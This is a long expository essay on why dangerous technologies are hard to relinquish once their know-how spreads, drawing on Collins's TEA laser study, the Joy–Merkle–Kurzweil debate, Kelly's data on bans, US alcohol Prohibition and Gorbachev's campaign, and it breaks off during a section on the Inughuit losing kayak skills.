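# Why a dangerous technology is hard to give up once its know-how has spread

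## What giving up a technology requires

Relinquishment is a decision to stop developing, making or keeping a technology. Governments and religious authorities have attempted it with many technologies, including guns, alcohol, margarine, human cloning and blinding lasers. Some bans lasted for generations, but others collapsed within a few years or held in one country while the technology flourished in another.

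Many writers on technology believe that attempts to give up a dangerous technology cannot succeed for long once enough people know how to make it. They argue that destroying the existing stock achieves little because the tools, written instructions and skilled people remain, and that no holder wants to go first without some reason to think the others will follow. The stakes are highest for technologies that could kill very large numbers of people, where even a minor breach of a ban might matter a great deal.

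### The parts of a technology

Suppose a town wanted to give up bread. The loaves are the product, and they are the easiest part to remove. Making them takes tools and materials, such as ovens, mills, flour and yeast. It also takes knowledge. A recipe is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy as texts, drawings or computer files. A baker's sense of when dough has been kneaded enough is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Feasibility knowledge is knowing that the thing is possible. Someone who has eaten a risen loaf will keep trying after a dozen flat ones, while a person who had never heard of bread would probably have given up. The people in the town would also still be hungry, so they would still have a reason to make bread.

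Other terms describe how hard it would be to regain a technology. Reconstitution time is how long a party that has given up a technology would need to regain it. A town that had given up baking would need an afternoon if its ovens were intact, but perhaps a year if it had to build ovens and train bakers. A chokepoint is a material, machine or supplier that production requires and few parties control, such as the only flour mill in a district. Black-boxing means building a skill into a machine or program that people without the skill can buy and use. A bread machine, for example, handles the kneading and timing, so someone who has never touched dough can make a decent loaf. Uninvention is the extreme case, in which so much tacit knowledge is lost that people would have to invent the technology again rather than copy it. Some scholars think this could happen even to nuclear weapons.

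Finally, assurance is a reason to believe that others have disarmed or will not exploit one's own disarmament. Inspections or a security commitment can provide it. Bakers who agree to close on Sundays have a similar problem. Each loses customers if another secretly opens, so each walks past the other shops on Sunday morning to check that they are closed.

With these terms the argument against relinquishment runs as follows:

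1. Removing the products leaves everything that people need to make more of them.
2. Removing the tools and materials as well buys time, but people who know how can rebuild or buy them, unless a chokepoint stands in the way.
3. Removing explicit knowledge is close to impossible once it has spread, because one surviving copy is enough to make others.
4. Tacit knowledge can disappear, but slowly, as practitioners retire or die without training anyone. No government can order people to forget.
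5. Feasibility knowledge and the wish to have the technology may outlast all the rest.
6. Every holder can see that all this is true of every other holder. Whoever gives the technology up is exposed to whoever cheats, and so will hold on to it without assurance.

How hard a technology is to give up depends partly on how much of the knowledge needed to build it is tacit, meaning skill learned through practice rather than from documents. If documents were enough, giving it up would be hopeless once they leaked, but if building it depends on practised skill, a community that stops practising loses knowledge that documents can't restore. How much of a given technology is tacit has to be established empirically, and one of the earliest careful attempts to do so was a study of a laser.

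### What the laser builders had to learn in person

The sociologist of science Harry Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. He writes that later researchers found it in fields including laser-building, nuclear weapons development, biological procedures and veterinary surgery. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe it as knowledge that scientists hold without articulating it and can gain only through social interaction. Some of it is physical skill in building and handling equipment. But even algebra has a tacit side, since pupils who remember being taught to solve equations don't remember learning that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ballpoint.

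*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of one device, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Gas lasers give more power at higher gas pressure, but at high pressure the electric discharge that drives them tends to collapse into an arc. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls "Origin" announced a laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure, when no other laboratory had got past about half an atmosphere. Origin had first run the device two years earlier, despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work, and it had stayed classified until the announcement.

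In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed members of all seven and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser was a small machine whose equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler of the two main designs could build another in a few days.

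No one Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The people who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, often repeatedly, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work at the source laboratory. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had first got its own laser working, and two respondents had tried and failed to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

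This was partly because the experts were unaware of some of what they knew. Only previous experience let a scientist at Origin see that the success of another laboratory's laser depended on its transformer's inductance, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. In another case, a source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories lost perhaps six months and £2,000 by not talking to each other.

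Some of this difficulty came from concealment rather than tacit knowledge. The university laboratories competed, and several scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Early articles served mainly to claim priority. By the time Collins wrote, much fuller instructions had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. One American laboratory was trying to build from them, and had started by telephoning the people who wrote them. Collins did not claim that building from written instructions was impossible in principle, and he conceded that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well.

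The study is about equally encouraging and discouraging for anyone hoping to stop a technology. Skill passed from person to person, so scattering the practitioners or closing the laboratories they learned from would have slowed its spread. But eighteen months after the first news of the laser, seven groups in one country had built one or were well into the work. The news itself had helped, because it showed that the experts' objections were wrong. A British defence laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind Origin on the more advanced design, though apparently neither had thought of the simpler one. Two Canadian firms had also begun to manufacture the laser, and a British laboratory whose own attempt failed bought one.

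### Von Neumann's doubt

The case against banning single technologies is older than the research on skill. In June 1955 *Fortune* published *Can we survive technology?* by John von Neumann (1955), a mathematician who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and was serving on the United States Atomic Energy Commission. He believed that technology had outgrown the territory of the nation state because its effects now reached across the whole earth. Before considering other solutions, he rejected the "pseudosolution" of holding back whichever invention looked most obnoxious.

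In *Can We Survive Technology?*, John von Neumann gave three reasons why banning a dangerous technology would not work. First, useful and harmful techniques are so close together, and the sciences behind them so intertwined, that in the long run only ending all technological progress would hold back any part of it. In his experience, even laborious efforts to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps half a decade. Second, countries would gain by breaking a ban, because harmful techniques are close to useful ones and have military value. The ban would therefore have to be enforced worldwide, but an authority strong enough to do that could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary. Third, and in his view most important, prohibiting invention goes against the whole ethos of the industrial age. He thought people might accept a ban after the disasters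 they feared had happened, but noted that two world wars had not been enough to persuade them.

Von Neumann offered no alternative cure. He preferred to end the use of war as an instrument of policy, but he doubted that this would happen soon, so he relied on patience, flexibility and intelligence.

The first reason is probably too strong, because it fits sciences better than weapons. The physics of fission is hard to separate from medicine and electricity, but a bomb factory is a particular building with particular suppliers, and a state can close it without ending physics research. It also seems odd to treat a delay of half a decade as failure. Matt Clancy (2024) argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that several years in which protective technology runs ahead of the dangerous kind could be quite valuable, especially if advanced artificial intelligence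 may arrive soon and bring defences with it. The value of a delay depends on how people use it. The enforcement argument is harder to answer, and it recurs in nearly all later writing on the subject.

### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

The word "relinquishment" entered this debate largely through Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took pains to show that he did not oppose technology in general. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices atom by atom) and robotics.

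Joy thought two features set these technologies apart from the weapons of the twentieth century. First, their products might copy themselves, so that a single robot or microbe could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Second, they would require only knowledge, not rare materials or large plants. Nuclear weapons had required both closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable. Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for what small groups or individuals might then be able to do. He added that companies had replaced government laboratories in doing most of the work, that they did it for profit, and that nobody was in a position to stop it.

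Joy argued for relinquishment after rejecting the alternatives. Emigrating into space would abandon most people and might carry the danger along. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, might be as dangerous as what they defended against. Relinquishment meant more than scrapping weapons. He wanted people to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". In his view, anyone can copy ideas freely and, unlike uranium, they don't have to be mined. "Once they are out, they are out", so the decision to give up a technology has to come before the breakthrough.

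Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create and are then easy for others to duplicate. Joy hoped that successes like this could become a habit, but he thought verification becomes harder the more closely the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. Nuclear work had split fairly well into civil and military, and tests left radioactivity that others could measure. The new fields had no such split, so he foresaw inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in buildings, with losses to privacy and commercial secrecy. Scientists would take an oath to blow the whistle. The lack of a split rather weakens the precedent, since governments ran the old weapons programmes and could decide to close them, while Joy wanted restraint from an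 industry with customers.

Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, advises the Foresight Institute, a group founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. The institute's *Merkle to ACM* reproduces a passage from his interview with the computing magazine *Ubiquity*, in which he argued that relinquishing a technology works only if it is 100 per cent effective. If a ban is 99.99 per cent effective, he reasoned, the 0.01 per cent who ignore it will develop the technology, and the most responsible parties will have excluded themselves from developing it.

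If a hundred thousand laboratories could build some device, Merkle's ban would leave ten. For a microbe that spreads by itself, one is enough, and Merkle uses this premise of Joy's against him. But if the device needs a scarce material or a thousand specialists, ten outlaw laboratories may fail. They would also have nobody to learn from. Collins's British groups learned from laboratories with working lasers, and a ban observed by nearly everyone would close laboratories of that kind. The holdouts would be roughly where Origin was at the start, though they would know that the device can work. Merkle's all-or-nothing standard also leaves out accidents, which worried Joy as much as malice did and which presumably become rarer when fewer people do the work.

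The historical record doesn't fully support either of them. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that reviews attempts to restrain technologies, Anders Sandberg concludes that "None of the bans have been watertight", so they all fail Merkle's test. But he finds that some worked better than others. Bans can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when decisions and enforcement are centralized. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong and when many parties have a say. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls and failed, largely because anyone could carry or send the code. Its 2006 law on internet gambling worked better because it targeted a chokepoint by stopping American banks and card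 companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers got round it, but no large market aimed at Americans developed.

Sandberg's pattern supports Joy's diagnosis but weakens the case for his remedy, because bans are least effective against technologies that require only knowledge.

In *Promise and Peril* (October 2000), Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, sought a position between refusing all restraint and giving up whole fields. He wrote that he shared Joy's alarm and often defended him against people who thought the dangers fanciful, but he thought the proposal was too broad. He saw nanotechnology as the outcome of a general trend towards smaller things, which countless projects were pursuing for different purposes, so there was no single effort to stop. Abandoning the field, he argued, would deny treatment to the sick and amount to economic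 suicide for whoever did it. Like Merkle, he also argued that it would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise.

Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists forgo physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating devices that carry their own instructions. In Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", each device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server and could not replicate without it. Kurzweil combined such rules with oversight by regulators, technical defences and police surveillance. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit of the computers and networks they infect. He granted that viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought people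 would respond much more strongly to a lethal threat.

People who follow a narrow rule of this sort give up little, so they have less reason to break it than they would Joy's version. But Merkle's objection applies equally to it, since a few people who want a free-living replicator can ignore a guideline as easily as a ban, and the permitted research will have trained them. Verification might even be harder, because if inspectors struggle to tell a forbidden field from a permitted one, they will struggle more to tell a forbidden design from a permitted one in the same lab.

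### Do bans only postpone?

These writers all argued from a handful of examples, but Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, tried to count every case. For *The Futility of Prohibition* he looked for all the large-scale prohibitions of the last 1,000 years, which he defined as official injunctions against a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. He found about 40. Among the longest were a century without guns in Japan under the shoguns, two centuries of restrictions on silk reeling in Italy and three centuries of restrictions on ocean-going exploration ships in Ming China. Most of the rest were much shorter. When Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, he saw that bans became shorter as technical change sped up. He concluded that prohibitions "are in effect postponements", and that a ban lasts little longer than the technology would have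 taken to become obsolete anyway.

Kelly's chart includes only prohibitions that have ended, which biases the durations downward, especially for recent bans. A ban that began twenty years before he drew the chart appears only if it had already ended, so it can show a length of twenty years at most, while a ban that began five centuries before could show any length up to five centuries.

The effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that every ban has always had the same small chance of ending in any given year, and that the average ban lasts 100 years. Nearly all the bans that began 500 years before the chart was made would have ended, after an average of about 97 years. About 18 per cent of those that began 20 years before it would have ended, after an average of just under 10 years. The chart would slope steeply downwards even though bans were not getting shorter. Kelly's trend may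 still be real, but a fair test would include each unfinished ban and treat its current age as the minimum it will last.

Sandberg's chapter describes such bans, including a 1977 convention against altering the weather as a weapon, a protocol against blinding laser weapons that came into force in 1998, and the widespread prohibition of human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Adding them to the record would do little to show that a ban can stop something people badly want, because hardly anyone wants to clone a human being, by Sandberg's account, and weather modification has never worked well enough for military use. Some of the old cases are also doubtful. Sandberg calls the Chinese sea bans highly debatable in content, length and effect, since their purpose and severity changed from one dynasty to the next.

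Kelly's observation that a technology banned in one place tends to thrive in another is better supported. Most of his cases are local bans, and they support von Neumann's point about worldwide enforcement. His claim that bans only postpone a technology is harder to test, because any ban still in force can be described as a postponement that hasn't ended yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses, has the same problem. It holds that all important basic capabilities will be obtained eventually unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, and no finite period of history could refute it. Kelly acknowledges that some people, including the Amish, find delay useful enough.

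### Four questions for any case

An average over 40 bans also mixes technologies that people gave up gladly with ones they fought to keep, so we have to rely mostly on individual cases. In each case, did the people who gave up the technology remove only the products, or also the workshops, the papers and the jobs of those who knew how to make them? What survived in storage, in other people's heads and in other countries? How long did rebuilding take, or how long would it take, if a party changed its mind?

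Giving up some technologies requires more trust between countries than giving up others. A country can close its breweries without any promise from its neighbours, but one that scraps its warheads may want many promises first. If its rivals feel the same way, every country can be left waiting for another to begin. Game theorists study this situation as the assurance game.

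## Alcohol prohibition in the United States

The United States banned alcohol without asking other countries to do the same. National Prohibition lasted from 17 January 1920 to 5 December 1933. The government's problem was that millions of its own citizens wanted a product that almost anyone could make.

### What the law banned

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of "intoxicating" drinks. Congress then passed the Volstead Act to enforce it and set the threshold at 0.5 per cent alcohol, so the ban covered beer and wine as well as spirits. According to the historian Jack Blocker in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), the low threshold stunned brewers, who had expected moderate-strength beer to stay legal, and shocked voters who had wanted to close the saloons but keep drinking at home, as many state laws had allowed.

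Drinking remained legal. The Volstead Act banned people from possessing liquor, except in their own homes for themselves, their families and their guests. Doctors could prescribe alcohol, churches could use wine, and breweries could sell "near beer" that stayed under the legal alcohol limit.

Section 29 of the Act, as quoted in *United States v. Picalas*, exempted anyone who made "nonintoxicating cider and fruit juices exclusively for use in his home", but juice ferments if left standing. According to Time's news report *PROHIBITION*, the federal judge Morris Soper ruled that the half-per-cent limit applied to drinks for sale and not to a household's own juice. In *People v. Sinicrope* a California court also exempted home-made juice if it was in fact non-intoxicating, and remarked that a wine of 13.13 per cent in another case was plainly intoxicating. Full-strength home wine was therefore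 illegal, but prosecutors would have had to prove its strength household by household. Time called the clause "the farmer's price for supporting Prohibition" and described a vineyard company that promised to ship juice that would turn into champagne in the customer's home.

Shops could also sell the ingredients. Growers discovered that the Act didn't ban grape concentrate, a sugary pulp that needed only water and time to become wine. Grocers could sell malt syrup, a thick extract of malted grain, as long as nobody advertised it for brewing. Manufacturers had it classified as food and promoted it for baking.

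### What people made at home

Yeast turns sugar into alcohol, and wild yeast already lives on grape skins. Anyone with fruit, a container and a few weeks can make an alcoholic drink alone. Many people did so before the ban. Wine History Project's *Home Winemaking During Prohibition in San Luis Obispo County* reports that 4,000 railway carloads of wine grapes left California in 1917, largely for home winemakers in the cities. Millions of other Americans must have watched a relative make cider, wine or beer. The government could close breweries, but it couldn't remove this knowledge, and it could hardly ban fruit, grain and sugar.

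Making beer from raw grain is harder than making wine, because the brewer has to sprout the grain and then steep it at the right temperature to turn its starch into sugar. Malt syrup was a case of black-boxing, since a factory did these steps and the customer added water and yeast, with hops for flavour. Grocery chains sold the syrup throughout the ban.

*Homebrewing During Prohibition*, an article in the hobby magazine Brew Your Own, puts the output of malt syrup at 438 million pounds in 1926 and 450 million in 1927. Only 500 or 600 shops had sold it before Prohibition, but by 1928 about 100,000 did. The article gives no source for most of its figures, but it does report an official estimate from the Prohibition Bureau, the federal enforcement agency. Using sales of hops, malt and other ingredients, the bureau estimated that by 1929 Americans were brewing 700 million gallons of beer at home,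 or about six gallons a head. Breweries in the early 1900s had produced nearly 19 gallons a year for every American, according to *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020). Any syrup that people used for baking would lower the home-brew figure, but only a very large amount would lower it much.

Grape sales also grew during Prohibition. Decanter's *California Prohibition* quotes the wine historian Thomas Pinney, who counted more than 26,000 carloads of fresh grapes leaving California in 1920 and more than 72,000 in 1927. Pinney told the Los Angeles Times in 1994 that everybody had expected the state's wine industry to disappear, but its grape acreage doubled between 1920 and 1925. Prices rose from as little as $8 a ton to as much as $200 before collapsing.

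Spirits take more equipment to make, because the distiller has to boil the fermented liquid and condense the vapour. Bourbon Veach's *Wickersham Commission* (2025), a post on a whiskey history blog, reports that the authorities seized 15,370 distilleries and 1,140,063 gallons of spirits in 1929. The blog attributes the figures to the commission that President Hoover appointed under George Wickersham to study law enforcement. Seizures are a poor measure of output, because they also rise when agents work harder. But agents were still finding more than 40 distilleries a day in the tenth year of the ban. They seized an average of about 74 gallons per distillery, which suggests small operators more than factories.

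According to the Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), lawbreakers at first lacked organization and experience, and some people were perhaps drinking stocks they had put by. Soon after 1921 it became clear that the law was much easier to break, and much harder to enforce, than anyone had supposed. Agents had particular trouble with private houses because, as Brew Your Own explains, they needed a warrant, which a judge could issue only on evidence that the occupants were selling liquor. When agents did catch a Nebraska lawyer named Frank Bartos with 700 quarts of home brew, the court let him keep his licence to practise.

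The magazine quotes John Koren, a writer on alcohol, who thought Americans were becoming "a nation of adepts in the making of intoxicants". If he was right, the ban increased the number of people who had the skill, because households that had once bought beer now had a reason to learn to make it.

### The breweries closed and the skill survived

Prohibition did destroy the legal industry. According to Blocker, the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent, and most of those left made little except industrial alcohol. Wineries fell from 318 in 1914 to 27 in 1925, and nine in ten legal retailers disappeared. Coors turned to near beer, porcelain and malted milk, but most firms closed for good. Small producers took over the liquor trade, reversing the usual course of industrialization.

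The government could find and close breweries because they were large, had addresses and paid taxes. Alcohol production in home kitchens was harder to detect, so the ban left the easiest ways of making alcohol in place.

Prohibition damaged the ability to make good beer and wine more than the ability to make alcohol, presumably because good beer and wine depended more on practised skill and specialized equipment. Hugh Fox of the United States Brewers Association, who had an interest in the matter, called home-brewed beer "troublesome and messy, and not very successful". He said that a light, wholesome beer required costly apparatus for sterilizing, filtering and refrigeration. Grape growers favoured hardy red varieties that could survive a railway journey, and the Wine History Project says that many fine varieties disappeared from production in the 1920s.

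Even so, the industry came back quickly. Congress allowed weak beer and wine again in the spring of 1933. By the day of repeal that December, California had 380 bonded wineries, more than twice as many as nine months earlier. American malt output doubled between 1933 and 1937. Firms that had made near beer or sacramental wine during Prohibition still had equipment and people who knew how to use it. Most home brewers went back to buying beer.

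### Did people drink less?

Bootleggers did not report their sales, so economists have had to infer how much Americans drank during Prohibition. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime that should rise and fall with heavy drinking, including deaths from cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and arrests for drunkenness. They estimated that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then climbed over several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Drinking was almost the same just after repeal as just before.

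Drinking did not jump after repeal in 1933, which might mean that the ban was no longer holding it down by then. But drinkers also had little money during the Depression, and some may have lost the habit.

All of these indicators have flaws. Cirrhosis deaths reflect a fall in consumption sooner than a rise, because a damaged liver recovers fairly soon after a person stops drinking, whereas renewed drinking takes years to kill. Arrests depend on how strictly the police enforce the law. Poisoned liquor can increase deaths from alcohol without anyone drinking more. Using several indicators together helps, since they aren't all wrong in the same way.

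It is also unclear how much of the fall the ban caused. Deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism had dropped steeply in the late 1910s, before national Prohibition, as states went dry and wartime restrictions took hold. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2004) used state-level death rates to separate these influences and concluded that constitutional prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent, while the earlier state bans had a minimal effect. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) judged the effect on drinking "modest and possibly even" positive. He suggested that drinkers might not care much about price, that the ban might have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices might not have risen substantially.

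The last of these is hard to reconcile with other work. Jacks and colleagues cite estimates that prices were at least five times higher during Prohibition. Even *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports contemporary figures showing that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and that of spirits by 270 per cent. Beer's larger increase makes sense because a smuggler's biggest cost is avoiding detection, and beer takes up far more room than whiskey with the same amount of alcohol. The institute says that people drank more spirits than before the ban. Blocker agrees that spirits made a comeback but says that the volume never reached its earlier level.

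He belongs to a group of historians who think the popular belief that Prohibition failed to reduce drinking is false. Before the ban, Americans of drinking age drank an average of 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year. After repeal, when tax records again made drinking measurable, the average was 1.2 gallons, and it didn't pass the old peak until the early 1970s. The Depression must account for some of this drop. But Jacks and colleagues point out that consumption of cigarettes, which no federal law banned, fell by only about 15 per cent per head between 1929 and 1933, while drinking in 1934 was 63 per cent below its 1910 peak.

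That is much lower than Miron and Zwiebel's 60 to 70 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from measuring against a peak year, and part may come from the tax record, which misses whatever people were still buying from bootleggers in 1934. Drinking stayed well above zero in all of these estimates. The early fall is well supported, but the size of the effect by the late 1920s is much less certain.

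### The effect on deaths

More recent studies look at deaths directly. Several use the fact that Prohibition ended at different times in different places, because repeal let states, counties and cities decide whether to allow alcohol sales. By 1935, some sales were legal in 835 cities, while 128 still allowed none. Jacks and colleagues followed deaths in cities as they began to allow sales. Deaths from non-car accidents, which include poisoning, fell by 11.6 per cent, which implies about 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year.

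The paper attributes this to the end of poisoned drink. Bootleggers had been redistilling industrial alcohol, and in the mid-1920s the government ordered manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove. Earlier estimates of deaths from poisoned drink ranged from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. The paper's figure is more transparent, but it relies on a broad category of accidents rather than a count of poisonings.

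In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2021), the same three economists found that infant mortality, by contrast, rose by 4.0 per cent in counties that went wet and by 4.7 per cent in dry counties next to them. They put the possible toll at 26,960 infant deaths, and concluded that repeal was probably bad for public health at the time despite the fall in poisonings. The dry counties had kept their bans, but alcohol still came in from their wet neighbours. How well a county's ban worked therefore depended on what its neighbours did, even though no one's security was at stake.

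Drinking in pregnancy is the most likely mechanism, and its effects may have lasted. A study summarized by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) found that people born in counties under state or federal prohibition lived on average 0.17 years longer in old age. The estimated gain was as much as 1.7 years for children whose mothers would otherwise have drunk. That larger figure depends on historical guesses about how many women drank, and the researchers warn against applying the results to other places or periods.

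Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that state prohibition laws significantly reduced deaths in the years before the national ban. They dated each law from when it came into force and allowed for counties that were already dry. However, Jacks and colleagues checked a small number of states in the historical dataset used for the county adjustment and found that about three-quarters of the entries were wrong, so this result needs more caution than the others.

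### Gorbachev's campaign

From 1985 to 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev's government in the Soviet Union cut alcohol production, raised prices and restricted where and when shops could sell drink, but did not ban alcohol. It was in a much stronger position than the American authorities had been, because the state owned the distilleries and the shops. People responded by distilling *samogon*, a home-made spirit, often from sugar, and sugar ran short.

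Home distilling doesn't seem to have made up for the lost supply. In *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (2012), Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller used archival records to compare drinking and deaths across Russia's regions from the 1970s to 2000. They found substantially fewer deaths in the campaign years. They also argue that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the 40 per cent surge in Russian deaths between 1990 and 1994. The increase was mainly among working-age men and in deaths from alcohol-related causes. Some of those men may have been heavy drinkers whose deaths the campaign had only postponed.

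Other researchers give more weight to privatization and the stress of economic collapse. The explanations are hard to separate because alcohol became cheap again just as the Soviet economy collapsed. The fall in deaths during the campaign is easier to interpret because it came before the collapse. As in America, restricting commercial supply seems to have reduced harm for a while, even though people could make their own alcohol.

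### Why so many holders matter

Merkle's claim that a ban must be 100 per cent effective has more force when a great many people have the skill. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each of *N* people who know how to brew gives it up with probability 0.999, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them give it up is 0.999^*N*.

| Number of holders | Average number who keep the skill | Chance that nobody keeps it |
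|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero |

If 100,000 people have the skill, even a fifty-fifty chance of removing it would require that only about one person in 144,000 refuse to give it up. For alcohol, a 0.999 chance that each person gives it up is much too high. Blocker cites a 1939 poll in which 42 per cent of Americans said they didn't drink at all, so more than half the country still had some interest in alcohol.

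The result depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. Suppose that all the brewers belong to one church and do what it says, and that there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it tells them to stop. Each brewer still gives up with probability 0.999, but the chance that nobody keeps the skill is now 99.9 per cent, however many brewers there are. Or suppose that exactly one of 1,000 brewers always carries on, because the trade becomes so profitable once the rest have left, and that each is equally likely to be that one. Each again gives up with probability 0.999, but the skill is certain to survive.

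Real brewers faced pressure both to stop and to continue. Churches, temperance campaigns and the law persuaded many people to stop at about the same time. But when prices rise several times over, each supplier who quits gives the others more reason to continue. Anyone who continues can also teach others, and a brewer who stops still knows how to brew. The simple calculation probably understates how hard it is to give up a skill this easy and profitable, but it might overstate the difficulty for a profession whose members all work for one government.

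### Prohibition as an analogy

People have cited Prohibition as a warning against many other bans. According to Blocker, the argument has been most effective against laws prohibiting tobacco and guns, while those waging the war on other drugs have ignored it. Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*, open their history with a reviewer who cited "the dreadful example of Prohibition" against the marijuana laws. On Prohibition's centenary, an economist writing in Boston University's *POV* column concluded that bans rarely work and that governments wanting to reduce smoking or vaping should raise the price instead. The drinks trade publication Cheers reported that the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin, in the journal *Science*, had called Prohibition a "blunt tool" for products that harm some users and protect others. Merkle and Kurzweil similarly warned that a ban on nanotechnology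 would drive it underground.

Jacks and colleagues think it best to treat Prohibition as a large price increase, since alcohol remained available. This weakens the economist's contrast between banning a product and raising its price. Prohibition was an unusually bad way to raise the price, because the extra money went to criminals instead of the Treasury and the alcohol became more poisonous.

The illegal trade was only one reason Prohibition ended. Blocker notes that in 1928, when speakeasies were already flourishing, voters elected Hoover, who supported the ban, over an open opponent of it. This is imperfect evidence of support for the ban, since people had other reasons to vote for Hoover during a boom. Blocker argues that opinion turned with the Depression, when repeal promised jobs and tax revenue. Alcohol had supplied a large part of the federal government's income before the ban, 35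 per cent of it in 1914. The Wickersham Commission put more weight on public hostility to the law, much of which it traced to lawless searches and shootings by the people enforcing it. On either account, whether a ban survives depends on politics and money as well as on how easily people can evade it.

The analogy with Prohibition fits best when many people have the skill, the ingredients have innocent uses, and one person can do the work out of sight. A ban on such a technology will probably close the large, law-abiding producers and leave the small ones. Stopping home brewers would have meant controlling malt syrup, and then grain and sugar, which would have made it increasingly hard for people to bake. This illustrates von Neumann's point that useful and harmful techniques lie close together. Producers may also switch to whatever is easiest to hide, as bootleggers did when they moved from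 beer to spirits.

Prohibition is a poor analogy for technologies that few people want. Tens of millions of Americans wanted to drink, but hardly anyone wants a warhead. Home brewing is also a poor guide to technologies that need large teams and specialized plants. The country's 1,300 breweries are a better comparison for those, and within ten years none of them was making full-strength beer. People who use the analogy usually remember that Prohibition failed, but not that it destroyed an industry.

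A ban on alcohol can also be useful even if it is imperfect. If people drink a third less, they suffer perhaps a third less of the harm, and it matters little that some brewers remain. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* rejects the idea that alcohol prohibition always fails and argues that partial bans can bring substantial health benefits with acceptable drawbacks. An imperfect ban on the self-copying microbes that Joy feared might still lower the odds of a disaster, but two-thirds compliance would not be a success.

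Finally, Prohibition was too short to test whether a society can forget a skill. It lasted just under fourteen years, so a brewer who lost his job at thirty was only in his forties when the breweries reopened, and nobody had to rediscover how to brew. The clearest candidates for practical skills that did disappear come from small, isolated communities.

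## Lost skills in Tasmania and north-west Greenland

The Inughuit of north-west Greenland, whom older books call the Polar Inuit, numbered only about 140 in the early 1860s, according to Up Here, a magazine about northern Canada. The ice of Melville Bay had isolated them for centuries. They had no kayaks, although their ancestors had made them.

Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10*, a history column, lists other things the Inughuit lacked: the umiaq (a larger open boat), the bird spear, the leister (a pronged fish spear) and the bow and arrow. Without boats, they spent the summer on land, living on food they had stored in the spring, and they couldn't hunt caribou because they had no bows. They adapted by living mainly on sea mammals, but life was hard and their numbers were falling.

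### How the kayak came back

In the usual account, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older, experienced people before they passed on what they knew. The survivors had no written instructions, and any kayaks left behind would have worn out.

Archaeologists think an epidemic probably contributed to the loss, but the timing is uncertain. *Up Here* describes a more gradual forgetting. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) re-examines a rare surviving kayak, found in Washington Land in north-west Greenland in 1921, and raises new questions about when the Inughuit stopped using kayaks.

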